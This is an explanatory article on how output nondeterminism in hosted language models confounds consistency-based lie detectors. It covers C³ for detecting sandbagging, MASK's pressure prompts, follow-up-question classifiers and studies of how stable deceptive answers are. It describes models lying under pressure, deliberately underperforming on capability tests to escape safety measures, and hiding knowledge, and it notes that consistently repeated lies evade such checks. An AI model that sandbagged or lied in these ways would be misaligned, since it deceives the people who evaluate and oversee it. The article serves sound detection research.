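# Output nondeterminism as noise in consistency-based lie detection for hosted language models

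## What does a consistency-based lie detector compare, and what can make the answers differ?

A consistency-based lie detector asks a language model for several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of deception. It needs only text, so anyone who can question the model can use it. This matters most for a *hosted model*, which runs on a provider's servers and which outsiders can reach only by having their software send requests to the provider's API (application programming interface). But a hosted model's answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to deception.

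Suppose a tester pastes a supply contract into a prompt and asks a hosted model, yes or no, whether the supplier may raise the price before the contract ends. The tester has set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. The model answers yes, but when the tester sends the identical request the next morning, it answers no.

The two answers may differ for several reasons. The model may have lied in one of them, perhaps because something in its instructions favours the supplier. It may be uncertain because the clause is ambiguous. Yes and no may have been so nearly tied that a tiny change in the arithmetic changed the answer. Or the provider may have put a different model behind the same name overnight. These explanations overlap, since uncertainty is a common cause of near-ties. The tester can be certain only that at least one answer is false, because yes and no cannot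 both be right. To show that a false answer was a lie, the tester needs to know more, starting with some idea of how the model came to produce a yes or a no.

### From scores to words

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or even bytes. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for its Claude models represents roughly 3.5 English characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it like this:

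P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the *temperature*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. The answer the tester sees is therefore one draw from a distribution. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models find causal structure in text, argues that the distribution is the model's proper output, rather than any single token.

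Suppose that only two tokens matter, "yes" with a logit of 5.2 and "no" with a logit of 3.0. At temperature 1, "yes" has a probability of about 90%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effective gap between the logits and raises that probability to almost 99%, while raising the temperature to 2 halves the gap and lowers it to 75%. If p is the probability of "yes", two independent draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at temperature 1, about 2% at 0.5 and about 37% at 2. These differences come entirely from the temperature, since the model's knowledge of the contract and its honesty are the same in all three cases.

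At a temperature of exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead always takes the token with the highest logit. This is called *greedy decoding*. It involves no random draw, but hosted models can still give different answers to identical questions. *Temperature*, a documentation page from the model provider Cohere, says that a temperature of 0 will always yield the same output, while Anthropic warns its customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs across calls even at zero. Anthropic's warning is the safer guide for hosted models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the changing load on the servers, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that hosted APIs currently offer no guarantee of determinism.

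Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, removes the randomness of sampling, but the logits themselves can still vary between runs. When two logits are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse the answer. If yes has a logit of 4.001 and no has 4.000, greedy decoding returns yes, but if the logit for yes falls by 0.002, it returns no. At temperature 1, the same shift would only move the probability of yes from just above 50% to just below it. In a longer answer, one changed token can also change later ones, because the model computes each token from the text before it.

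### What an API shows and hides

A tester who could see the logits would spot a near-tie, but an API shows less. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a temperature between 0 and 2, a bias that the tester can add to the logits of specific tokens, and a *seed*, a number meant to fix the random draws. OpenAI has deprecated the seed and does not guarantee that it makes results repeatable. The tester can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position with their log probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities. These are the most useful option for a consistency check, because the text alone shows only which token was selected.

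Log probabilities are also often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it). OpenAI cautions that support for its settings differs by model. In a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that log probabilities are not available for reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. However, the same user still received some from GPT-5.1.

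Some hosted models no longer let the user set the temperature. GPT-5 does not, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that a request with a non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can do so on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's current request reference, *Create a Message*, lists neither a temperature nor a seed. A tester therefore could not run the contract test as described on several recent models, whose answers all involve some sampling randomness that the tester cannot turn off.

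An outside tester does not see the model's weights, its activations (the internal numbers it computes on the way to the logits), the hardware, or the other requests that share the machine. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the tester does not see the raw chain of thought either, because Anthropic returns at most a summary of it.

### Lies, beliefs and other answers

Most of the detection literature defines a *lie* as a statement that a model makes while believing it false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts this definition and notes that it is broader than everyday usage, which typically also requires an intent to deceive. The definition is narrower than "false statement", since a model that misreads a contract and reports what it found is mistaken but not lying. If a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green, the model lies only if it still believes otherwise.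 It may instead have come to believe the new claim or have learned the sentence as a reflex.

Detecting a lie then depends on knowing what the model believes, which no API reports. Asking the model directly is often enough when it has no reason to mislead, provided the tester checks that the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased. But a model that is lying may well keep lying when questioned. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the tester then has to infer what the model currently believes from how it answers in other contexts. A *context* here is the wording and framing of a question, such as a paraphrase, a role, or an incentive to answer one way.

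*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats an instruction-following model as knowing the answer to a question if it answers correctly at temperature zero with no added context. A wrong answer to the same question in another setting then counts as a lie. This rule avoids counting ordinary ignorance as lying, and it is probably about right for questions such as the capital of France. But it infers what the model believes from a single temperature-zero answer, which is a problem if that answer can change from one call to the next.

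A prompt can also change what a model believes, and this deeper difficulty would remain even if every call were repeatable. Smith and colleagues give the example of a system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) that tells Google's Gemini it is Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then says that it is Qwen, which contradicts what it says elsewhere. They think it is better to describe the prompt as having updated the model's belief about itself than to call the answer a lie. Role-play raises a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that models can adopt personas, such as a conspiracy theorist, that take very different claims to be true.

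For this reason, Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. They say some earlier work accepted a contrary belief in any context. The stricter requirement seems closer to what people mean by lying, but it is harder for an outside tester to check, because most of the tester's evidence is answers from other contexts. They also acknowledge that the reasoning is somewhat circular, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it said already amounts to detecting a lie.

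A *consistency check* is any test that compares several answers from one model and treats disagreement as evidence of lying. It is an obvious first method for a customer or journalist working through an API, who cannot look for traces of lying in the model's activations as researchers with access to its internals can. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that checking consistency works on humans, and add that with a language model the questioner can reset the conversation and replay it in different ways. The simplest version is *resampling*, in which the tester sends the same prompt again in a fresh conversation. Other versions change the context, for instance by removing an incentive that the first prompt contained. Testers hope that honest answers will agree because they reflect the same belief, and that lies will vary because they depend on invention or on a motive the tester can remove.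 These checks miss a lie that the model tells the same way in every context.

### Disagreement without a lie

Now suppose that the model is honest throughout. Its answers about the contract can still differ.

*Sampling noise* is variation that comes from deliberately choosing tokens at random at temperatures above zero. If a model gives "yes" a 90% probability, the sampled answer will be "no" in about one conversation out of ten.

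*Serving noise* is variation in the logits that comes from how the servers compute them, even when the model, prompt and settings stay the same. A request sent to a busy server may get slightly different logits from an identical request sent when the server is quiet, and the model may then choose a different token if the top two are nearly tied. Chauvin and colleagues call this variation unintentional, unlike the intentional variation that temperature introduces.

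*Model drift* is a change over time in the model or software behind an unchanged API name. Cohere's *predictable outputs* guide warns that "under-the-hood updates to the model may invalidate the seed", so the same question and seed may produce "yes" in March and "no" in June.

A perfectly repeatable server running an unchanging model would have no serving noise or drift, and greedy decoding would remove the sampling noise. Answers could still disagree, because models are sensitive to wording. "May the supplier raise the price?" and "Is the price fixed until the contract ends?" are nearly the same question but have opposite answers. Their tokens differ, so they produce different logits, and an honest model that reads the clause poorly may answer yes to both. On the repeatable server it will do so every time, so resampling can't show that the contradiction is an accident. This is a problem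 for any check that changes the context to draw out a lie, because changing the context also changes the wording.

A model may still be lying even when sampling noise explains why its answers differ. Suppose it has read the contract correctly but, under pressure from its instructions, gives the false answer with 90% probability and the true one with 10%. If two samples disagree, sampling noise is the immediate cause, but one of the answers is a lie, and the tester sees the true answer only because sampling is random. An honest model that cannot make sense of the clause might also split 90 to 10, and a tester with only the text could not distinguish the two cases.

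If a tester finds contradictions in 30 out of 100 pairs of answers, those contradictions may therefore come from lies, ignorance, wording, sampling, the servers or an unannounced update. The tester still has to determine how much of the disagreement is due to lying.

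## How do these detectors turn differing answers into a verdict?

A detector reduces the answers it collects to a single number and reports a lie when that number crosses a threshold. One published design compares answers to paraphrases of the same question. Another compares an answer to a neutral prompt with an answer given under pressure, and a third asks unrelated questions after a suspected lie. Variation that doesn't come from lying affects the number at a different point in each design.

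Researchers usually grade a detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a detector can rank answers fairly well and still give poor verdicts if its threshold is badly set.

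### Paraphrases of one question

The design closest to plain resampling is Cross-Context Consistency, or C³. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues presented it in *Same Question, Different Lies* in 2026, first at an ICLR workshop and then at ICML. (*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) also uses the name C3, but for a measure of how credible a model's answers are.) C³ is meant to detect *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that sandbags by giving an answer it knows is wrong is lying. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, and a model that failed on purpose could escape the safety measures that its real abilities call for.

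The tester rewrites a test question in several ways, sends each version to the model and keeps the answers. An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The score is the mean distance. For k answers with vectors e_1 to e_k, averaging over every pair gives

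score = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} d(e_i, e_j)

Five paraphrases would require five calls and produce ten pairwise distances. A high score counts as evidence of sandbagging. The method needs no labelled examples and no adjustment for each model. Lin and colleagues say other measures of consistency, or other ways of combining them, would fit the same framework.

C³ assumes that real inability is stable and feigned inability is not. A model that has confused two chemical compounds should name the same wrong compound however the tester phrases the question. A model that knows the right compound but is hiding it has to choose a wrong one each time, and its choices may not match. The lay summary of *Same Question, Different Lies* compares the first model to a struggling employee who makes mistakes on the same things every time, and the second to an employee who is only pretending to struggle and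 has to decide each time where to hold back.

The premise holds only if the honest model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. If it instead guesses evenly among four options, two of its answers will disagree 75% of the time. Two answers from a sandbagging model that avoids the right option and picks evenly among the other three will disagree only 67% of the time, so C³ would rank the two models in the wrong order. A sandbagging model with a fixed rule, such as always giving the second-best answer, would be even more consistent. How often real models behave in these ways has to be measured.

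According to *Same Question, Different Lies*, C³ kept a usable signal where other text-only methods failed. The tests covered sandbagging caused by prompts and by fine-tuning, with explicit instructions and in more natural settings. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a companion paper by the same group, reports that cross-context consistency caught 67% of sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest cases. If 100 of 1,000 test results came from sandbagging, a tester would flag 67 of them along with 45 of the 900 honest results, so about 40% of the accusations would be false. The companion paper concludes that the problem remains open, which fits these rates better than the lay summary's claim that C³ "reliably detected fake incompetence".

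The companion paper is mainly about a different kind of detector, a classifier trained on embeddings of honest and deceptive text. The classifier caught 89% of lies when the test mixed several models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. C³ avoids this problem by comparing a model only with itself. But if the provider of a hosted model replaces it after the third of five paraphrases, C³ will compare two models and may report the difference between them as sandbagging.

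The other kinds of variation also affect C³. Sampling noise adds to every distance. Serving noise can too, when a near-tie makes two long answers diverge, although embeddings reduce the effect because two wordings of the same answer should lie close together. Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with because every prompt in the set is different, so the score doesn't measure how far apart the answers to one unchanged prompt would be. As a result, an honest model that misreads one of the paraphrases looks much like a dishonest one.

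### A neutral question and a pressured one

A tester who suspects a particular motive can ask the question with and without it. In the contract example, the tester would first ask neutrally whether the supplier may raise the price, then ask again after telling the model to act as the supplier's sales assistant and reassure a nervous customer.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into 1,500 examples. Each centres on a proposition with a blank to fill, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was or was not above 5%. A human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact without telling it to lie, while neutral questions about the same fact give it no such reason.

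The software sends the pressure prompt once. It then asks the neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions about related details if the proposition has only two possible values. Another language model, the judge, reads each reply and records which value of the proposition the reply asserts, if any. Ordinary code then compares the values. Ren and colleagues chose this method because a judge that compared the replies directly proved unreliable.

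If the neutral answers agree, their shared value is the model's belief, B. The example counts as a lie if the pressured statement, S, asserts a different value. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has "no belief" and the example does not count as a lie, whatever the model said under pressure. A pressured reply that commits to no answer counts as evasion.

This rule protects the neutral answers from noise much better than the pressured answer. If an honest model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with or without pressure, and its calls are independent, all five neutral answers will agree about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). The other 41% of the time, the verdict is "no belief", which loses an example but doesn't falsely label it a lie. The pressured answer, however, comes from a single call. It will contradict a settled belief about one time in ten, so the benchmark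 would label roughly 6% of all such examples as lies although the model never lied.

Ren and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on that single call. They ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any of the ten replies contained one. The rate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, and the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. GPT-4o's verdict must therefore have changed between runs on at least roughly a fifth of the examples. Some of those changes may be errors by the automated judge, which had to classify ten replies per prompt instead of one. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge's verdict matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

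The researchers also checked the lies themselves. After GPT-4o answered a pressure prompt, they asked it a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking it out of its role. Excluding evasive replies, its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. The judge is therefore unlikely to have misread most of the labelled lies. The result is weaker evidence against noise, because a model can also identify an accidental slip as false when asked about it afterwards.

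The larger weakness of this design is that the pressure prompt can add a role, a task and several paragraphs of text along with the motive. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* gives some idea of how much such changes matter. It tested four models on 120 pairs of related reasoning questions under six configurations. Contradictions were about twice as common when the two questions in a pair were asked under different configurations as when they were asked under the same one. Changing the configuration therefore produced contradictions, but about half of those found across different configurations would have appeared anyway. Ren and colleagues reduce part of the problem by excluding prompts that cite new evidence, because these might change what the model believes.

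Model drift matters if it happens between the neutral questions and the pressured one. The judge may also be a hosted model, and then its provider can change it too.

### When the labels come from the same procedure

To test a detector, researchers need known lies, which they often get by the same neutral questioning. According to Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), a call for new test data, the test set Liars' Bench contains 72,863 labelled lies and honest responses from four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Its makers measured belief by looking for consistent responses in contexts without direct pressure to lie. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that has built detectors for such data, describes the procedure as querying the model several times without pressure, then labelling a later response by whether it contradicts the consistent answer. In 2026, Anthropic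 also elicited a belief before applying pressure when it generated lies in 12 settings.

Noise can therefore affect the ground-truth labels as well as the detector. If an honest model's answer flips by chance under pressure, the procedure labels it a lie, and a detector that correctly calls the model honest is scored as wrong. These false labels may raise a consistency check's score, because questions on which the answer flips easily are more likely to be mislabeled and are also the ones on which repeated answers disagree. A detector that measured only instability could then score above chance.

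Labels are more reliable when the model must answer consistently over more repeats. In one experiment, EleutherAI asked the model Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, then kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. A question that the model gets right on 90% of calls would pass this filter only 59% of the time. But the filter also removes the questions on which the model wavers, where noise does the most harm to a consistency check. Someone who questions a hosted model about a contract cannot discard the clauses on which it wavers, so a detector may do worse there than on its benchmark.

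Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to noise. One part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. If a model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings and incorrectly under a harmful one, the dataset labels the incorrect answer a lie. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers, it disagreed with the official answer for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A faulty answer key doesn't by itself explain the higher rate among lies. One possible reason is that a model is more likely to change its answer on a badly posed question, and a sample is only labelled a lie if the answer changes.

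### Questions after a suspected lie

In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced a detector based on a model's answers to unrelated questions asked just after a suspect statement, rather than on a comparison of two answers to the same question. They hypothesized that a model that has just lied will answer those unrelated questions differently from one that has not.

They wrote 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Of these, 24 concern lying, 10 ask for simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless. The software adds one question to the end of the conversation, records the answer, resets the conversation to the suspected lie and adds the next question. Each answer becomes a number x_i, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a logistic regression combines them:

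P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_i w_i x_i)))

Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the constant b and the 48 weights w_i on 70% of a set of 1,280 lies and 1,280 truthful answers from GPT-3.5, and kept the other 30% for testing. Like consistency checking, their method collects many answers from one model, but it compares them with a learned pattern instead of with each other.

A second version replaces each yes or no with the difference between the two log probabilities. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

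x_i = log P(yes) − log P(no) = (z_yes − z_no) / T

At a temperature of 1, logits of 5.2 for "yes" and 3.0 for "no" give "yes" a probability of 90%. If a preceding lie lowers the "yes" logit to 4.0, the difference between the logits falls from 2.2 to 1.0 and the probability of "yes" drops to 73%. "Yes" is still the most likely answer, so the text version records no change.

This explains much of the gap between the two versions. In role-played scenarios where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed, the text version with all 48 questions had an AUROC of 0.76. With only the ambiguous questions, the text version scored 0.62 and the log-probability version 0.81. One of the ambiguous questions is a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A model that follows this request will give the two words nearly equal probability, so serving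 noise can easily change its answer.

If an API doesn't return log probabilities, the tester could estimate them by asking each question many times. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. If the true probability of yes is 90%, 100 calls estimate the log-probability difference with a standard error of about 0.33. That is precise enough to detect the shift in the example above, but not a shift a quarter of that size. At 100 calls per question, a 48-question test would need 4,800 calls for one verdict, which would be expensive.

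Model drift is a particular risk here because the detector's weights were fitted to an earlier model's behaviour. The weights learned from GPT-3.5 also worked on Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.80, but on one fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Some of the experiments also needed a different threshold from the rest, and choosing a threshold requires labelled lies, which an outside tester rarely has.

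Later results have been poor. In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues retrained the log-probability version separately for each model they studied. They began with prompted lying, in which a system prompt instructs or pressures a model to answer trivia questions falsely when it can answer them correctly. Across a range of open-weight models, the classifier's median *balanced accuracy* was 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing again scores 0.5. The study covered 31 models, but the researchers could not train the classifier on those whose reasoning they could not turn off, because it needs an immediate yes or no. Many hosted models would present the same problem.

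They then tried it on 13 *model organisms*, models that researchers train to show a behaviour they want to study. Some denied knowing the user's gender while reasoning privately that they knew it, and others made deliberate mistakes in mathematics, but only in English. On these models, the classifier's median balanced accuracy at the chosen threshold was 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.85 for prompted lying on the same underlying models. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62, which still reflects a slight tendency to score lies above honest answers.

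The likely explanation for this low accuracy is that the pattern the classifier learned from one kind of lie did not carry over to another. Random sampling of the follow-up answers cannot explain it, because the classifier used log probabilities directly. The model's training does not seem to be the main cause either, since balanced accuracy was still only 0.51 when the researchers gave an ordinary model the gender secret in a system prompt.

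A competition in July 2026 produced a similar result. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) invited teams to build detectors for models induced to lie in different ways. EleutherAI reports that the organisers' unrelated-questions baseline averaged an AUROC of 0.567 over six combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.445 to 0.786. EleutherAI's own text-only entry reached 0.926 on the same data. The entry mainly had a second model answer the question and then check the suspect model's claims against its own knowledge, which is closer to fact-checking than to consistency checking. EleutherAI cautions that many of the lies were factual claims that a second model could check this way.

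These results are evidence against relying on a pattern learned from other lies. They are less relevant to C³ and MASK, which compare a model's answers with one another and so depend much more on how stable those answers are. The table shows where output nondeterminism can affect each design.

| Design | Quantity read | Calls per verdict | Sampling noise | Serving noise | Model drift | Wording and context |
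|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C³ | Mean distance between answers | One per paraphrase | Affects every answer | Matters when near-ties change the meaning | Matters if the model changes between paraphrases | Differs in every comparison |
| Neutral and pressured questions (MASK) | Contradiction between the pressured answer and a settled belief | Four or six, plus the judge's | Causes false alarms mainly through the single pressured answer | Same, when the answer is nearly tied | Matters if the model changes between neutral and pressured calls, or if the judge changes | Large, because pressure rewrites the prompt |
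| Follow-up questions, text | 48 yes-or-no answers | 48 | Affects every answer above temperature zero | Greatest for ambiguous questions | Matters at any time after training | Questions are fixed, but the conversation before them varies |
| Follow-up questions, log probabilities | 48 log-probability differences | 48 | None in the follow-up answers | Small shifts in each difference | Matters at any time after training | Same as for text |

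## Do lies vary more than honest answers?

Resampling and C³ both assume that lies are less stable than honest answers. If a model repeats its lies as reliably as its honest answers, disagreement between its answers is not evidence of lying. The most direct support for the assumption comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that measured how easily language models' answers to moral dilemmas changed.

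### Flip rates in moral dilemmas

Each dilemma has an honest option and a deceptive one. In one, a manager praises the model for an analysis that a teammate produced, and the model must choose between correcting the manager and accepting the praise. Correcting the manager costs it a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. They wrote some of the dilemmas themselves and adapted others from an existing dataset, DailyDilemmas. The main tests used six open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families. When a model had to answer immediately, it favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and reasoning first generally made it more honest.

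The researchers tested stability by having each model reason through a scenario five times at temperature 1. They grouped the results by the first recommendation and counted how often the other four differed from it. Deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The same happened when they changed the scenario's wording, punctuation and option order, and when they added random noise to the model's activations at every step of its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deception is *metastable*, meaning that it lasts only until a small disturbance returns the model to honesty.

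The study measures recommendations to deceive, not lies. A model that recommends accepting the praise hasn't said anything it believes to be false, and may sincerely think accepting it is the better choice. The researchers acknowledge that a recommendation doesn't show what a model would do under stress. The result is therefore indirect evidence about lies, and a simpler explanation accounts for part of it.

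### How much the base rate explains

Pick a scenario at random and draw two answers to it, X₁ and X₂, each either honest (H) or deceptive (D). If the model and settings stay the same, the two draws are *exchangeable*, which means that swapping their order changes none of the probabilities. "Deceptive then honest" is then exactly as likely as "honest then deceptive":

P(X₁ = D, X₂ = H) = P(X₁ = H, X₂ = D)

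The flip rate from deceptive answers is the left-hand side divided by P(D), the overall share of deceptive answers. The flip rate from honest answers is the right-hand side divided by P(H). When we divide the first rate by the second, the two equal terms cancel:

(flip rate from D) / (flip rate from H) = P(H) / P(D)

If 80% of answers are honest, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The calculation's only assumption about deceptive answers is that they are less common.

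Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 dilemmas twice. It always answers 700 of them honestly and 100 deceptively, and on the other 200 it is equally likely to do either, so 80% of its answers are honest overall. About 50 pairs of answers will go from deceptive to honest and about 50 from honest to deceptive. The first answer is deceptive in about 200 dilemmas, so the flip rate from deceptive answers is 50 out of 200, or 25%. From honest answers it is 50 out of 800, or about 6%. Deceptive answers flip four times as often, even though the model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive on every dilemma where its answer varies.

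This is enough to explain the direction of the resampling result. The 80% figure comes from immediate answers, but in the resampling test the models reasoned first, which made them more honest. The expected ratio there is therefore probably above 4, and at 90% honesty it would be 9.

The same arithmetic can make wrong answers look less stable than right ones even when the model isn't lying. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, report that adding irrelevant context flips individual answers in ways that don't show up in overall accuracy. If a model's accuracy is 80% both with and without the extra text, as many answers must change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Wrong answers then flip at four times the rate of right ones, because there are a quarter as many of them.

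The ratio also reverses when a model usually lies. If a system prompt makes a model lie in 80% of its answers, its honest answers will flip four times as often as its lies. Whichever kind of answer the model gives less often is more likely to flip on resampling, so a tester who treated every flip as a sign of lying would flag a higher share of honest answers than of lies.

### What the base rate leaves open

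The derivation doesn't directly cover activation noise, because runs with and without added noise are not exchangeable. But when there are only two options, the same ratio follows from a weaker condition, that the overall share of honest answers is the same with and without the noise, because the flips in the two directions must then be equal in number. A higher flip rate from deceptive answers is therefore not enough to show that they are fragile. The noise would also have to make the model more honest overall. The same applies to paraphrases. When the researchers added noise only once, just before an immediate answer, it mostly had no significant effect. They suggest that the noise has to build up during the reasoning.

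An overall shift of this kind does occur in sandbagging. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise to models' weights. Ordinary models got worse in a predictable way, but the noise could improve the scores of models that were underperforming on purpose. Equal numbers of flips in each direction would have left those scores unchanged. However, the method needs access to the weights, which users of hosted models don't have.

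Yuan and colleagues' best evidence for real fragility comes from a different experiment. They took pairs of reasoning traces that led to the same recommendation and recorded the model's hidden state (its internal activations) just before each answer. They then moved the state step by step from one to the other, and counted the path as surviving if the probability of the shared answer stayed above 50% throughout. In Gemma 3 12B, all 192 paths between honest answers survived, but only 161 of the 192 between deceptive answers did (83.9%). The base rate doesn't explain this gap, because the experiment used equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs and didn't count flips between draws.

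The gap differs widely between models, though. In Olmo 3 7B, 100% of honest paths and 49.7% of deceptive paths survived. In Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, all paths of both kinds survived, and gaps appeared only after the researchers added noise. So in some models, deceptive recommendations seem to occupy a smaller or more broken-up region of the internal space. This doesn't mean that two deceptive answers sampled through an API will disagree more often than two honest ones.

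A fair test would match scenarios on their base rates, comparing some in which the model deceives about 90% of the time with others in which it is honest about 90% of the time. Resampling alone can't distinguish the two groups, because two draws disagree about 18% of the time in both. The tester would therefore add a disturbance, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant paragraph, and check which group's usual answer changes more often.

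The tester would need to choose the scenarios using many draws, and measure the change using separate ones. When most answers are honest, chance probably plays a larger part in a result of nine deceptive answers out of ten than in a result of nine honest ones. A scenario with the deceptive result would therefore tend to look more honest on a second round of draws, even if the tester had changed nothing.

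There is better reason to expect lies to vary when a question has more than two possible answers, since usually one answer is true and many are false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) examined the internal predictions of a Llama model that had been told to lie about the capital of Australia. At the question mark, the predictions pointed clearly to Canberra. Two tokens later they were spread over several false answers, including Sydney and Perth, and by the last token of the prompt they had settled on Melbourne. This spread could plausibly make lies differ between samples, but it is a single example, and the lie would be perfectly consistent if the model settled on Melbourne every time.

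### Ignorance or strategy?

Even if lies vary more than true answers, a tester still has to distinguish them from honest mistakes. On this problem, two lines of research interpret the same observation in opposite ways.

The older approach treats inconsistency as a sign of ignorance. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, then sampled 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. If the model has learned a fact, most versions should contain it, but an invented detail should change from one version to the next. Human annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. Checking each sentence against the other versions identified the inaccurate ones considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did.

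Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the idea further. Their method samples several answers to a question, usually ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. When only text is available, *semantic entropy* is calculated from the share of answers p(c) that falls in each group c:

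semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Semantic entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 if all ten answers mean the same, about 0.33 if they split nine to one between two meanings, and 0.69 if they split evenly. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues use the word *confabulation* for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant in one sample and a similar but incorrect one in the next. They explicitly exclude lies told in pursuit of a reward and errors that a model has learned and consistently repeats. Semantic entropy can't distinguish these causes, though, because it would also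 be high for a model whose lies changed from sample to sample.

C³ rests on the opposite premise, that honest mistakes are stable. Suppose a model names five different wrong compounds in reply to five versions of a chemistry question. A tester reasoning from semantic entropy would conclude that the model doesn't know the answer, while a tester using C³ would suspect that it does know and is hiding it. *Is This Your Final Answer?* also compares answers across contexts but, like the first tester, treats instability as a sign that an answer is poorly supported.

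Each reading fits one kind of ignorance. A model that has learned a misconception will tend to repeat it, while one that has learned nothing relevant will tend to guess. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) draws a similar line between questions that a model gets wrong in every wording and questions that it gets right in at least one. (It calls the first kind "confabulation", a term Farquhar and colleagues use for answers that vary.) C³ works well if most honest mistakes are stable, and semantic entropy works well if most vary.

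A model can also know the right answer and give a wrong one without lying. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studied nine Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of their wrong outputs, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 20% at the point where it committed to a final answer. If a tester resampled from that point at temperature 1, the correct answer would appear at least 20% of the time. The tester would see a false statement followed by a true one, as when a lying model occasionally tells the truth, although this model had no reason to deceive.

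Other honest errors are stable. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found in *HACK* that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they can produce the right one, and that these errors are more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations. Chakrabarti (2026) examined runs of consecutive false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first, perhaps because each new claim builds on what the model has already written.

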